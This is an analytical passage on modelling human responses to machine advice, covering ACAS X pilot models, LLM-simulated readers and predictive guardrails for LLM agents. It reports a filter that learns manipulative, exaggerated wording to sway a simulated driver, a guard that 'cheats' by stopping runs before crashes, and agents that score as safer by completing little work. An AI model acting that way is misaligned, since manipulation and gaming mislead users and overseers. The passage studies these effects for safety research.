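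Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, sort models of people into three types. Descriptive models describe behaviour in words, computational models produce numerical predictions when run, and formal models support proofs about every situation they cover. A safety argument needs models of the machine, its surroundings and the human, and Wang and Pinto consider the human model the hardest to build. Engineers design the machine and usually know the physics of its surroundings, but much of what shapes a person's behaviour is hard to describe formally. They add that safety analysis has traditionally treated the operator only as a safeguard against the machine's failures, although operators fail too.

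### A pilot as a gain and a delay

One very simple formal model dates from the 1960s. Duane McRuer, an American control engineer, and his colleagues studied pilots who watch an error on a display and move the stick to remove it. Pilots adapt to the aircraft, so pilot and aircraft together behave in much the same way whether the aircraft is sluggish or lively, at least near the frequency that matters most for stability. In this crossover model, the error *e* shrinks at a rate proportional to its size a moment earlier:

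d*e*/d*t* = −*K* · *e*(*t* − τ).

The gain *K* is how strongly the pilot corrects, and τ is the delay in the pilot's perception and muscles. The error provably dies out if *K*τ is below π/2, or about 1.57. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a gain of 2 per second gives *K*τ = 0.6, so the error dies out. A gain of 6 per second gives 1.8, and the pilot's corrections produce growing oscillations.

The model describes a person's response with only two numbers, and the proof establishes stability. The model suits a trained person doing one continuous task who wants the error to be zero. It leaves out decisions, so it cannot predict whether a pilot will obey a spoken instruction.

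### What the pilot may do after an advisory

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing for large aircraft. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which another aircraft (the intruder) comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Its only output is instructions to the pilot, given through a display and a voice message. It can give 16 different advisories about climbing or descending, or report "Clear of Conflict", which means that the pilot doesn't need to do anything.

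Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories in the Next-Generation Airborne*, describe each advisory by a direction and a target vertical speed. "Climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" becomes "up" and "1,500". The pilot must start to comply within a delay δ and then accelerate towards the target at no less than a minimum rate *a*ₗₒ. For a first advisory, the ACAS X specification sets δ at 5 seconds and *a*ₗₒ at a quarter of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. For a strengthened advisory, the figures are 3 seconds and a third of *g*. After the delay, a pilot who has received an upward advisory is complying as long as

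*v* ≥ *v*ₗₒ or *a* ≥ *a*ₗₒ,

where *v* is the climb rate, *v*ₗₒ the target and *a* the upward acceleration.

This is an action bound. The pilot may not ignore the advisory, but she may climb faster than the target, accelerate harder than the minimum and change the acceleration at any time, and the proof covers every such choice. During the delay she may also accelerate the wrong way, up to a separate limit.

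### From the action bound to a safe region

For an upward advisory, the worst permitted pilot is the one who does least. If she responds at once, she accelerates at exactly *a*ₗₒ until she reaches the target speed and then holds it. After *t* seconds she has gained a height of

½*a*ₗₒ*t*² + *vt* while she is accelerating, and

*v*ₗₒ*t* − (*v*ₗₒ − *v*)² / (2*a*ₗₒ) afterwards,

where *v* is now her climb rate at the start. Every other obedient pilot flies on or above this path. An intruder is therefore safe if, at each moment, it is more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below the path. The safe region contains all the starting positions of the intruder for which this is true.

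Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same altitude, and one pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. If she responds at once, she is 100 feet higher after 5.6 seconds, so the advisory must come at least 5.6 seconds before the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. If she flies level for 5 seconds first, it must come at least 10.6 seconds before. If she may instead accelerate downwards at half of *g* during those 5 seconds, she could be sinking at 80 feet per second when she begins to comply, and the advisory would have to come about 45 seconds before. The assumption about how she behaves in those 5 seconds therefore changes the required warning time by more than half a minute, although Jeannin and colleagues remark that so large an acceleration in the wrong direction may be unrealistic.

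Jeannin and colleagues wrote the encounter as a short program that can repeat three steps any number of times: the system picks an advisory that passes the region's test, the pilot picks any permitted acceleration, and the aircraft move according to their equations of motion. They proved by induction, as in the proof for the safety filter, that no number of repetitions leads to a near collision. They checked the proof with KeYmaera X, software for proofs about systems that mix decisions with continuous motion.

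Staying silent also requires a proof, as refusing does in the tablet example. In the model, the system may show "Clear of Conflict" only if at least one advisory would still be safe after the time until the system's next decision plus the pilot's delay in responding.

When Jeannin and colleagues presented their first results, the designers of ACAS X found the condition too restrictive. The system is designed to disturb pilots as little as possible, so it often begins with a mild advisory that would not be enough on its own. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined an advisory as "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it so. The new proof also needs upper limits on the pilot's vertical acceleration and speed, typically half of *g* and 10,000 feet per minute, because a pilot who climbs too aggressively will be in the wrong place if the next advisory is to descend.

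### Counterexamples in the real tables

These theorems are about regions, but ACAS X chooses advisories from a table of scores. Jeannin and colleagues considered the table intractable to verify directly, so they compared version 13 of it with the regions at each of its 648 billion stored combinations of altitude, speed, distance, angle and previous advisory. The comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the test and another advisory would have passed.

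Under the strict condition, they checked some 196 billion states and found about 15 billion counterexamples, many of which ACAS X could resolve with later advisories. Under the safeable condition, the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed pilot. Both extremes come from the longest delay they tested, the lower for a pilot who barely accelerates before complying and the higher for one who may accelerate at up to half of *g*. In another 11 to 14 billion states, no advisory met the condition. The conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary, so failing them does not necessarily mean a state is dangerous.

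In one counterexample to the strict condition, the pilot is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 4,000 feet away, 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If both continue, they reach the same altitude while still about 1,900 feet apart and are about 560 feet apart vertically when they pass. The table's advisory is "Do Not Climb". A pilot who obeys at once levels off and passes about 30 feet from the intruder, unless a later advisory corrects the first. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour through simulation and was correcting it.

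The proof method produced this useful result because the model included a pilot who obeys the advice. An analysis that measured only pilot compliance would have recorded this encounter as a success.

The proof assumes that the intruder flies straight at a constant vertical speed and that the system knows every position exactly. The comparison did not cover how ACAS X interpolates between stored states. The model also does not include a pilot who ignores an advisory or receives instructions from another source. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after air traffic control and TCAS, the older collision-avoidance system, gave conflicting advice.

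### An intruder with a pilot of its own

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, treat the intruder's pilot as a second player who may accelerate vertically up to a limit and, in one of the models, also change direction horizontally. They assume the worst case because a confused pilot may do the same damage as a hostile one, even though no real intruder tries to collide. The limit is physical and depends on the type of aircraft. They could not prove safety without it, because a more agile intruder could always force a collision.

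Jeannin and colleagues prove that every permitted way of obeying the advice is safe, whereas Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the advised pilot has a winning strategy. This means that some manoeuvre open to her avoids the collision whatever the intruder does within its limit, but she still has to choose that manoeuvre. The corresponding theorem for the tablets would be that the adult *can* stay within eight tablets after reading the reply. That is equally true of M2, M1 and a refusal, so the theorem would not help anyone choose between them.

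### A probabilistic model of the same pilot

Neither proof gives the probability that a pilot responds in time. The designers of the system's logic needed one to choose the advisories with the lowest expected cost. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, uses a Markov decision process in which a pilot who receives a first advisory has a 1/6 probability of responding immediately and, if they haven't yet responded, the same probability at each one-second step after that. The average delay is 5 seconds. After a change of advisory, the probability is 1/4 per step and the average delay is 3 seconds.

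In the smaller of the two models, which has 13 pilot states, a pilot who doesn't respond to a new advisory stops following any advisory. In the larger one, which has 49, a pilot who was following the old advisory may keep following it. The system has to reverse a descent earlier for such a pilot, because he may keep descending after it tells him to climb. Someone who has read message M1 and then a correction might likewise keep acting on M1. But if a model tracks both the latest message and the one a person is following, the number of reader states grows with the square of the number of messages. A menu of 1,000 replies would require about a million reader states.

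The vertical part of the model, which includes the pilot, has about 472,000 states with the smaller pilot model and 1.75 million with the larger. The horizontal part has about 730,000. Because Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer could treat the two parts separately, a computer found the best advisory for every vertical state in 2.5 minutes with the smaller pilot model and 11.5 minutes with the larger.

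They then simulated half a million encounters to see what happens when real pilots differ from the assumed ones. The table gives near mid-air collisions per 100,000 encounters.

| Advisory logic | Pilots with a fixed response | Pilots as in the 13-state model | Pilots as in the 49-state model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for a fixed response | 5.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| Optimised for the 13-state model | 5.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
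| Optimised for the 49-state model | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| TCAS | 11.3 | 26.9 | 20.6 |

The logic built for predictable pilots has about 2.4 times as many near collisions with pilots who follow the 13-state model as with predictable pilots, and 1.6 times as many with pilots who follow the 49-state model. The logic built for the 13-state model, which allows for variable behaviour, does almost as well with predictable pilots as the logic designed for them, and the difference is well within the statistical error. The comparison covers only three kinds of simulated pilot, none of whom permanently ignores a first advisory that stays on display.

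Combining the two treatments of the pilot gives a very loose limit on risk. Jeannin and colleagues' proof with the standard delay assumes that the pilot responds within 5 seconds, but if pilots respond with probability 1/6 at each step, about a third take longer. Those pilots leave the action bound, so the combined limit on the risk of collision is about 0.33 for an encounter with an advisory. The simulated risk per encounter is several thousand times smaller, because most encounters need no advisory and most late responses still prevent a collision. To reduce the probability of leaving the bound to one in 10,000, the analyst would have to allow a delay of about 50 seconds, by which time most encounters are over. Proving the worst case and then estimating how often people leave the bound is a valid method, but the result can be too pessimistic to use, even for trained pilots.

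Von Essen and Giannakopoulou analyzed a Markov decision process based on the ACAS X design using probabilistic model checking, a method between proof and simulation that computes exact probabilities within a model. Jeannin and colleagues object that this analysis inherits many of the design's own assumptions, including its division of continuous motion into steps, and that it has to be repeated for every new version. An independent model of the encounter can expose errors that the designers and their model share. The designers were aware that their probabilistic model might not represent the real world adequately, and *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) addresses that concern.

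### Pilots who respond differently in different encounters

The probabilities above are the same in every encounter. Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, estimated them from tens of thousands of encounters that US radars recorded. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds. They learned a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which others, from the records and used it to build a table of response probabilities for each kind of encounter. When they simulated dangerous encounters with this table and with a single average probability, the average underestimated the collision risk.

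For example, suppose pilots respond to 90 per cent of advisories in harmless encounters and 30 per cent in dangerous ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Ignoring an advisory leads to a collision one time in a hundred in dangerous encounters and never in harmless ones. The true risk of collision per encounter is then 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.0035. Using the average response rate of 60 per cent for both kinds gives only 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.002. An average over readers of medical advice would also understate the risk if the people with the most tablets were the least likely to keep to the limit.

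Londner and Moss covered only advisories to climb or descend, and only the first in each encounter, so that no earlier advisory could influence the response. They left out delay and acceleration because their radar data were too coarse to measure them. The records also lacked data on some likely influences, such as whether the pilot had seen the other aircraft, which may be a good reason not to comply.

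### Operators and drivers in a model checker

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (2015), by Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, includes a scenario in which a drone watches a network of roads, partly on its own and partly under an operator's remote control. They aim to synthesize a plan, deriving it from the model instead of checking an existing one. The analyst's knowledge of the operator can be probabilistic, nondeterministic or both. If the probabilities are known, the model is a Markov decision process, and if the operator may choose freely, the operator becomes a second player in a game. A later version of the work, *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (2016), uses the model checkers PRISM and PRISM-games.

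The state of such a model includes the operator's workload and fatigue. For instance, an operator might recognise a target in 95 per cent of images when fresh and in 80 per cent after ten images without a break. With 50 places on the map, two levels of workload and a count of images from 0 to 10, the model has 1,100 states, and a model checker can quickly find the flight plan most likely to succeed.

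The arithmetic is easy because the model represents a person's fatigue as a counter. Wang and Pinto report that workload has no generally accepted formal definition and that hidden states such as trust, boredom and vigilance are hard to measure directly. They also cite evidence that performance suffers when workload is too low, so a model in which less work is always better would leave out the effects of boredom.

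Elfar, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, model a drone under attack as a game. An adversary feeds the drone false data to draw it off its path, and an operator occasionally checks its reported location. The operator is part of the defence, as readers are when an assistant's developer asks them to check its answers.

Sadigh and colleagues (2014) modelled car drivers by learning ranges of transition probabilities from experimental data. They then verified properties of the resulting model, distinguishing attentive from distracted drivers. The ranges are convex sets, which Puggelli and colleagues' polynomial-time method can handle. Suppose a distracted driver leaves the lane on 5 of 100 test bends. The usual 95 per cent range for the true probability is about 1.6 to 11.3 per cent, so the probability of leaving the lane at least once in ten bends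 is between 0.15 and 0.70. With 500 departures on 10,000 bends, the range for ten bends is roughly 0.37 to 0.43. More data therefore give a much narrower range, which holds as long as the drivers on the road resemble those in the experiment.

Recent verification theory could make ranges like these easier to check. A 2025 paper by Mertens and colleagues gives a rule for proving part by part that a probability only rises or only falls as a parameter grows, though the paper has no human component. If collision risk always fell as compliance rose, a verifier would need to check only the lowest plausible compliance. That can't be assumed, because the obedient pilot is the one in danger in the "Do Not Climb" counterexample, and readers who follow bad advice are in the same position.

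### Tasks with mistakes added

A model can also start from the procedure a person is supposed to follow. Matthew Bolton and Ellen Bass write the steps of a task as a formal model and generate versions in which the operator skips a step, repeats one or performs a wrong one, up to a chosen number of errors. A model checker searches all the resulting sequences for one that violates the safety specification. With a colleague, they applied the method to a pump that patients use to give themselves painkillers, and found a problem that arose from an error made while programming the pump.

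Limiting the number of errors keeps the search manageable. A procedure of ten steps has 21 versions if the operator may skip or repeat at most one step. With up to two such errors it has 201, and with up to three it has 1,161. The analyst doesn't need to know how probable any error is, and the model checker returns a specific sequence that a designer can act on. Experiments are needed to find out whether people actually make the predicted errors.

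M2 could be treated as a short procedure: take one tablet, note the time, count the tablets so far, and stop at four. The method would generate the error of skipping the count, which leads to harm if the packet is large enough. Someone who overdoses deliberately is pursuing another aim, not making a mistake in following this procedure. Task models suit professional operators partly because an employer has already decided what the task is.

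### Why these analyses were feasible

ACAS X has 16 advisories about vertical speed, and a designer can write the meaning of each as a direction and a number, so the modeller only has to describe responses to 16 messages. M2 also contains numbers, but "as needed" in M1 has no agreed numerical meaning, and an assistant that writes freely can produce any number of phrases like it. If the assistant could only choose from a fixed menu of replies, the modeller would again have a limited set of messages to cover.

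Pilots learn what each collision-avoidance advisory means before they receive one in flight, and they want to avoid the collision as much as the designers do. This makes a bound on their actions, such as "complies within 5 seconds", plausible, although radar records show that many pilots do not comply. The public gets no training in how to read an AI assistant's sentences, and some readers have aims that the designer would not share. A hospital that trained its nurses to use an assistant with a fixed set of replies would be much closer to cockpit conditions.

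Because an encounter is short, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's calculation covers only the next 39 seconds. This keeps the model small and leaves little time for anything outside it to affect the outcome. The tablet specification, by contrast, covers 24 hours, during which the adult may sleep, forget, talk to a friend or buy another packet.

The measurements may be the hardest condition to replace. Every second, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's system uses Bayes' rule and the aircraft's vertical speed to update the probability that the pilot is following each advisory. In their example encounter, the system gives compliance a probability of 95 per cent ten seconds after the pilot starts to respond, and it could have changed the advisory at any point before then. The pump that Bolton and Bass studied could also record each dose it gives. An assistant that has sent M2 to someone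 with an ordinary packet has only the next message as evidence, if there is one.

These systems also have a boundary that is easy to draw, around two aircraft, their pilots and the air between them. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that system failures often result from drawing the boundary too narrowly, around the mechanism and its direct users. They expect natural language to make this worse, because it embeds an AI system more deeply in its social surroundings than its designers may realise. They cite a hazard analysis by Jatho and colleagues, which found previously unrecognised social and technical hazards in a machine-learning system for monitoring prescription drugs. Bloomfield and Rushby regard proposals for guaranteed-safe AI as speculative and prefer to surround AI components with simpler guards.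 But a guard on a medical assistant also needs a boundary, and someone would have to decide whether it includes the friend who asked on the patient's behalf and the shop that sells the second packet.

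## Simulations that use language models in place of readers

ACAS X has only 16 advisories, so engineers could write down what a pilot may do after each one. Nobody could do this for every sentence an AI assistant might write. A developer can instead use a second language model as the reader, since it can respond to any text. This model receives the assistant's sentence and picks an action, and a simulator works out what happens next. The results apply to people only as far as people behave like the simulated reader.

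### Training a safety filter on a simulated driver

Pandya, Bajcsy, Fisac and three colleagues built such a simulation in *From Refusal to Recovery*. They trained a safety filter called ReGuard, a small language model that serves as both monitor and fallback. In their main test, a car moves at a constant 10 metres per second along a track with two round obstacles. Every half second, the driver steers left, right or straight ahead.

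ReGuard first steered the car itself, working from a written description of the scene. It reached the goal in 77.3 per cent of runs, compared with 39.5 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85.2 per cent for a controller given the car's exact position. Its monitor recognised 99 per cent of the actions from which the fallback could still recover, but only 56 per cent of those from which it could not. Theorem 1 requires a monitor that correctly predicts whether the fallback can recover, so it does not cover ReGuard even when no reader is involved.

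In the second version, "Backseat AI Driver", ReGuard can only write a sentence of advice. A fixed copy of Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, reads the sentence and steers the car. The filter is trained on the car's distance from the nearest obstacle or track edge after the language model has acted, and on the car's progress towards the goal. Nobody has to label sentences as safe or unsafe, because the filter learns to choose words by their consequences.

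Pandya and colleagues gave the driver one of two personas. The plain driver has no special instructions. The "urgent" driver follows advice only if it sounds very urgent, and otherwise steers in a different direction from the one advised. The table shows how often the car reached the goal or failed. In the remaining runs it did neither.

| Driver | Source of advice | Reached goal | Failed | Steps with advice |
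|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 44.9% | 54.7% | 0% |
| Plain | ReGuard, when its monitor detects danger | 64.2% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Plain | Untrained model, at every step | 82.4% | 16.6% | 100% |
| Plain | ReGuard, at every step | 84.9% | 15.1% | 100% |
| Urgent | None | 26.4% | 67.8% | 0% |
| Urgent | ReGuard, when its monitor detects danger | 41.6% | 57.1% | 72.4% |
| Urgent | Untrained model, at every step | 42.9% | 56.7% | 100% |
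| Urgent | ReGuard, at every step | 53.3% | 46.5% | 100% |

The adviser's prompt contained the correct action, computed by the controller with exact knowledge, so the test measures only whether the adviser can get a driver to take that action. This was easy with the plain driver. The untrained model reached the goal in 82.4 per cent of runs, and ReGuard came within a third of a percentage point of the controller's success rate when it steered directly. With the urgent driver, ReGuard fell 32 percentage points short of the controller, although its prompt also stated the rule that this driver follows. An assistant that knew the safe dose for certain, and knew how the adult would decide whether to believe it, might therefore still fail often.

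When ReGuard advises only in case of danger, it has another advantage over a chatbot, because the simulation lets the monitor evaluate the driver's intended action before the driver commits to it. To do the same, the assistant in the tablet example would need access to the number of tablets the adult was about to swallow.

Training also taught the filter how to persuade. In the example runs, it told the plain driver that steering left would bring the car closer to the goal. For the urgent driver, it stressed the danger of the obstacle and put the recommended action in capital letters. The safety margin doesn't penalise exaggeration, so training favours whatever wording influences this particular driver. The driver's prompt contains only the current situation and the latest advice, so it can't get used to alarms. A person who received an urgent warning every half second would probably start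 ignoring them. Training a filter on a fixed reader teaches it which messages influence that reader, and this brings back the risk of manipulation that Bajcsy and Fisac hoped to reduce with a worst-case analysis.

The simulation also drops the worst-case opponent of Bajcsy and Fisac's game. It uses only the outcome that the simulated driver produces, rather than the minimum over human actions. Pandya and colleagues claim no formal guarantee, though they mention that one could add a statistical guarantee after training. That guarantee would hold for drivers from the same source as those in the test, which here means more runs of Llama 3.1 with the same two prompts. No people took part in the experiment. A larger model might follow its persona more consistently, but that would not make the persona more realistic.

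One of the comparisons shows that a simulation can make a refusal look better than it is. When a language model drove the car, a guard that stopped the run on detecting danger had the lowest failure rate, because the run ended before the crash. The car reached the goal no more often than without the guard. Pandya and colleagues describe this as cheating. A test that ended when the assistant declined to answer would likewise give M0 a perfect record, whatever the adult then did with the packet.

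### How reliable the predicted consequences are

ReGuard's predictions are numbers inside a neural network. Other guardrails use a language model to describe in words what an action would lead to, then judge whether the result breaks a rule. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI agents that operate computers. In its example, an agent changes a computer's version of the Python language to get one project running, which looks harmless but breaks other programs that depend on the old version.

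Chen and colleagues' guardrail raised the share of tasks in which the agent complied with the safety rules from 87 to 99 per cent on one set of tasks and from 54.8 to 97.6 per cent on another. The agent also completed more tasks. When the researchers removed the part of the guardrail that predicts long-term consequences, compliance on tasks with delayed risks was 93.1 per cent, almost the same as the 93.2 per cent without any guardrail, which suggests that the prediction helped.

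Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the same style of prediction a harder test in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They ran four newer language models as agents on two kinds of simulated task: digital work such as filing and publishing reports, and household jobs such as pouring water. Each agent worked without predictions, with predictions it could request and ignore, and with a gate that blocked any action whose predicted risk was too high. The table compares the results without predictions to those with the gate. Safety and completion are scores out of 100, and the last column is the share of household runs confirmed as both successful and safe.

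| Agent | Safety, digital tasks | Completion, digital tasks | Safe success, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate made all four agents safer on digital tasks, but three of them completed less of the work. On household tasks, only Gemini improved. With the gate, the models also had to process 6.3 times as much text on digital tasks and 3.15 times as much on household tasks.

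The middle setting is the closest to advising a reader, because the agent decides what to do with the prediction. The agents asked for a prediction in 25 to 47 per cent of digital tasks and in at most 16 per cent of household tasks. After receiving one on a digital task, they changed their next action in 88 to 95 per cent of cases, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was between 0 and 20 per cent. Measuring only whether advice changed behaviour would therefore have overstated its effectiveness.

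Zhao and colleagues measured the predictions themselves by giving seven models recorded runs and asking whether a given later action would be risky, up to the sixth action on digital tasks and the third on household ones. Accuracy is a misleading measure because most actions are harmless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are risky, and a model flags 10 of those and nothing else. Its accuracy is 96 per cent, but its recall, the share of risky actions it catches, is 20 per cent. In the study, recall dropped sharply after the first action for several models, even where accuracy stayed fairly steady. The drop was uneven, and some models recovered at later actions. Recall was often low on household tasks when a model had general safety guidance instead of the rules for the task.

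This supports the short-horizon designs described earlier, but only partly, because correctly predicting the next step was not enough to ensure safety either. Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictions for Qwen with the result of executing each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in the runs.

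In one household run, the task was to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch. The agent proposed pouring again, and this time the predictor's risk estimate was 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. Its output mentioned that the strip was still live but described the hazard as manageable. The agent poured, and the run failed both the safety check and the task.

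Some of the safety gains didn't depend on the predictions being right. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanations given to Qwen with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points while completion fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions, so that safe actions were labeled risky and risky ones safe, the safety score was 90.1, but the completion score was 13.7, and an agent that does so little has few chances to break rules.

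The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so both sets of results may be right. Neither study required predicting what a person would do. A researcher can try an action on a copy of a file system before approving it. The adult with the tablets can't be copied, so the nearest substitute for trying M2 on them is to try it on a language model that imitates them.

### How closely simulated people match real ones

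Researchers call a simulation of a particular individual a digital twin. They give a language model a person's earlier answers and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a much-used dataset, Twin-2K-500, which contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions on topics such as demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reports that twins based on this dataset reached an accuracy of 0.717 on individual answers, or 87.7 per cent of the human ceiling. That ceiling works out to about 0.82, and it is below 1 because people don't always repeat their answers when asked again.

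*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) shows that a digital twin's high score may owe little to information about the individual. Its measure gives partial credit for near misses, so random answers already score 0.629. Twins given a person's demographics and hundreds of answers about their character and choices scored 0.748, while twins given only the demographics scored 0.746, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) also concludes that richer personas fail to make language models faithful to individuals. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a test with personality questionnaires, many models stayed close to what is typical of the population, and low average error was no evidence that they had captured any particular person. GPT-4 did best, but only on some traits.

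A response model has the more specific task of predicting reactions to a message. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) tests something closer to this, predicting how people rate messages on their content and on how far they help with coping and quitting. Without personal data, language models predicted the exact rating in 24 to 39 per cent of cases. Digital twins raised this to the low or mid 40s. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.18 and 0.24. The best system got the direction of the rating right in 62 to 72 per cent of cases, depending on the question. This is useful for choosing between drafts of a message, but the model still gets many readers' reactions wrong. A rating also records only an opinion of the message, and someone can approve of a limit on tablets and still forget it.

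Simulating conversations introduces a further error. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of AI agents. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too much alike and showed too little frustration or ambiguity. They also gave more positive feedback than people did. Agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with people, so a developer who tested only on simulated users would overestimate the agent's success rate.

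*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) identifies one cause. In τ-bench, the simulated user receives a goal and can't decide to drop it. Google's ConvApparel project told its simulated shoppers to quit if they became too annoyed, but they were still not fully realistic. In the tablets example, leaving is one of the reactions that matter most. A simulation whose users always write back would omit the adult who closes the laptop after a refusal and guesses a dose.

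There is less evidence that these simulations are accurate over longer periods. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) reports that language models still have significant difficulty reproducing continuous sequences of behaviour. To predict an overdose after M1, a simulation would have to get the whole sequence of doses right.

### Guarantees about averages

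A public authority that limits the number of people harmed each year needs a simulation that is accurate on average across readers. Simulated people have performed best at this. *Mind the Gaps* reports that prompted models have reproduced classic findings in aggregate. But *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* reviews earlier work in which models often failed to reproduce human patterns in surveys. Models also often failed to do so on SimBench, a collection of tasks ranging from moral decisions to economic choices.

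A simulation can also get the average right and the comparison between two replies wrong. Suppose half of the readers receive M1 and half M2, and 15 per cent go over the limit after M1 and 5 per cent after M2, so 10 per cent do overall. A simulation in which 10 per cent go over after either reply matches the total exactly but shows no difference between the replies. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes the general point in its title. To compare replies, an analyst needs evidence that the simulation predicts the effect of changing the message. In a 2024 preprint cited by *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), Luke Hewitt and colleagues used language models to predict the results of social science experiments, which is the right kind of test for this purpose. A simulation that did well on opinion surveys would still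 need to be checked on how people take tablets.

### Guarantees about individuals

A simulation must predict individuals accurately if it is to support a guarantee for each reader or an assistant that tailors its replies to the person. The twin studies give little reason to expect this accuracy. A simulation that mostly predicts typical behaviour will be least accurate for forgetful or desperate readers, whom the guarantee is supposed to protect.

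*Mind the Gaps* notes that training a model to match the distribution of human answers can make its individual answers less accurate. Suppose 70 per cent of adults keep to the limit and the simulator can't tell which ones. If it predicts that everybody keeps to the limit, it is right about 70 per cent of them but predicts no overdoses. If it picks 30 per cent at random to go over the limit, it gets the overall rate right, but its accuracy on individuals falls to 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent. A developer who selects simulators by individual accuracy would choose the first, which is useless for estimating risk.

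### Guarantees about rare reactions

Whether a reply meets a specification that limits harm to one reader in a thousand depends on the most extreme reactions. The twins based on Twin-2K-500 varied much less than the people they imitated. For example, suppose the number of tablets adults take in 24 hours follows a bell curve with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. About 3.8 adults in a thousand then take more than eight. If the simulation has the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.2, a fifth too small, it predicts about 0.43 in a thousand. The reply would then pass in simulation, even though the real rate is almost four times the limit.

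The usual comparisons also include too few people to detect such an error. A reaction with a probability of one in a thousand should occur about twice among 2,058 people, and will probably not occur at all among 451. Running the simulation more times does not solve this, because it adds no people to the comparison.

A simulated reader can reveal that the action bound in a worst-case proof is too narrow, although no sample from a simulator can show that the bound is wide enough. If a simulated reader takes "as needed" in M1 to mean a tablet every hour, the analyst can consider whether a person might do the same and, if so, add that reaction to the bound. A developer could also instruct simulated readers to misunderstand, forget or ignore the advice, as Pandya and colleagues did with the urgent driver, without telling the adviser which kind of reader it has.

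Simulations may also reduce the number of people needed for a study. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) says this should be tested separately for each quantity, and warns that realistic behaviour is not enough. The reduction depends on the correlation ρ between the simulated and real responses of the same people. Even with unlimited simulated responses, standard methods reduce the number of people needed by at most a fraction ρ². If ρ is 0.3, the 190,000 readers needed to estimate a harm rate near 0.0005 become about 173,000. If the simulated readers never overdose, their responses have no correlation with real overdoses, and the study still needs all 190,000 readers.

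## Controlled experiments on how real people respond to advice

Experiments with real people rarely come close to 190,000 readers. The largest experiments on AI persuasion up to 2025 had 76,977 participants in total, and they measured political opinions, not injuries. An analyst can still learn from a smaller trial how people react on average, and sometimes how much they differ. If even one participant acts outside an action bound, the trial also shows that the bound is too narrow.

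### Medical advice

Self-triage, in which someone with symptoms decides whether to seek emergency help, see a doctor or manage at home, is the closest situation to the tablet question that researchers have tested. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a systematic review, reports that language models working alone chose the right level of care in 58 to 76 per cent of cases, depending on the study, and laypeople working alone did so in 47 to 62 per cent. These figures don't show whether a layperson who consults a language model does about as well as the model.

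*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a randomised trial in which this did not happen. Participants judged cases before and after using either ChatGPT or Ada, an app built to assess symptoms. The table shows how often they were right.

| Type of case | ChatGPT, before → after | Ada, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 54.8% → 54.2% | 53.2% → 64.5% |
| Emergency | 68.2% → 90.9% | 63.6% → 81.8% |
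| Non-emergency care | 83.8% → 85.7% | 82.8% → 83.4% |
| Self-care | 16.3% → 8.1% | 13.1% → 36.9% |

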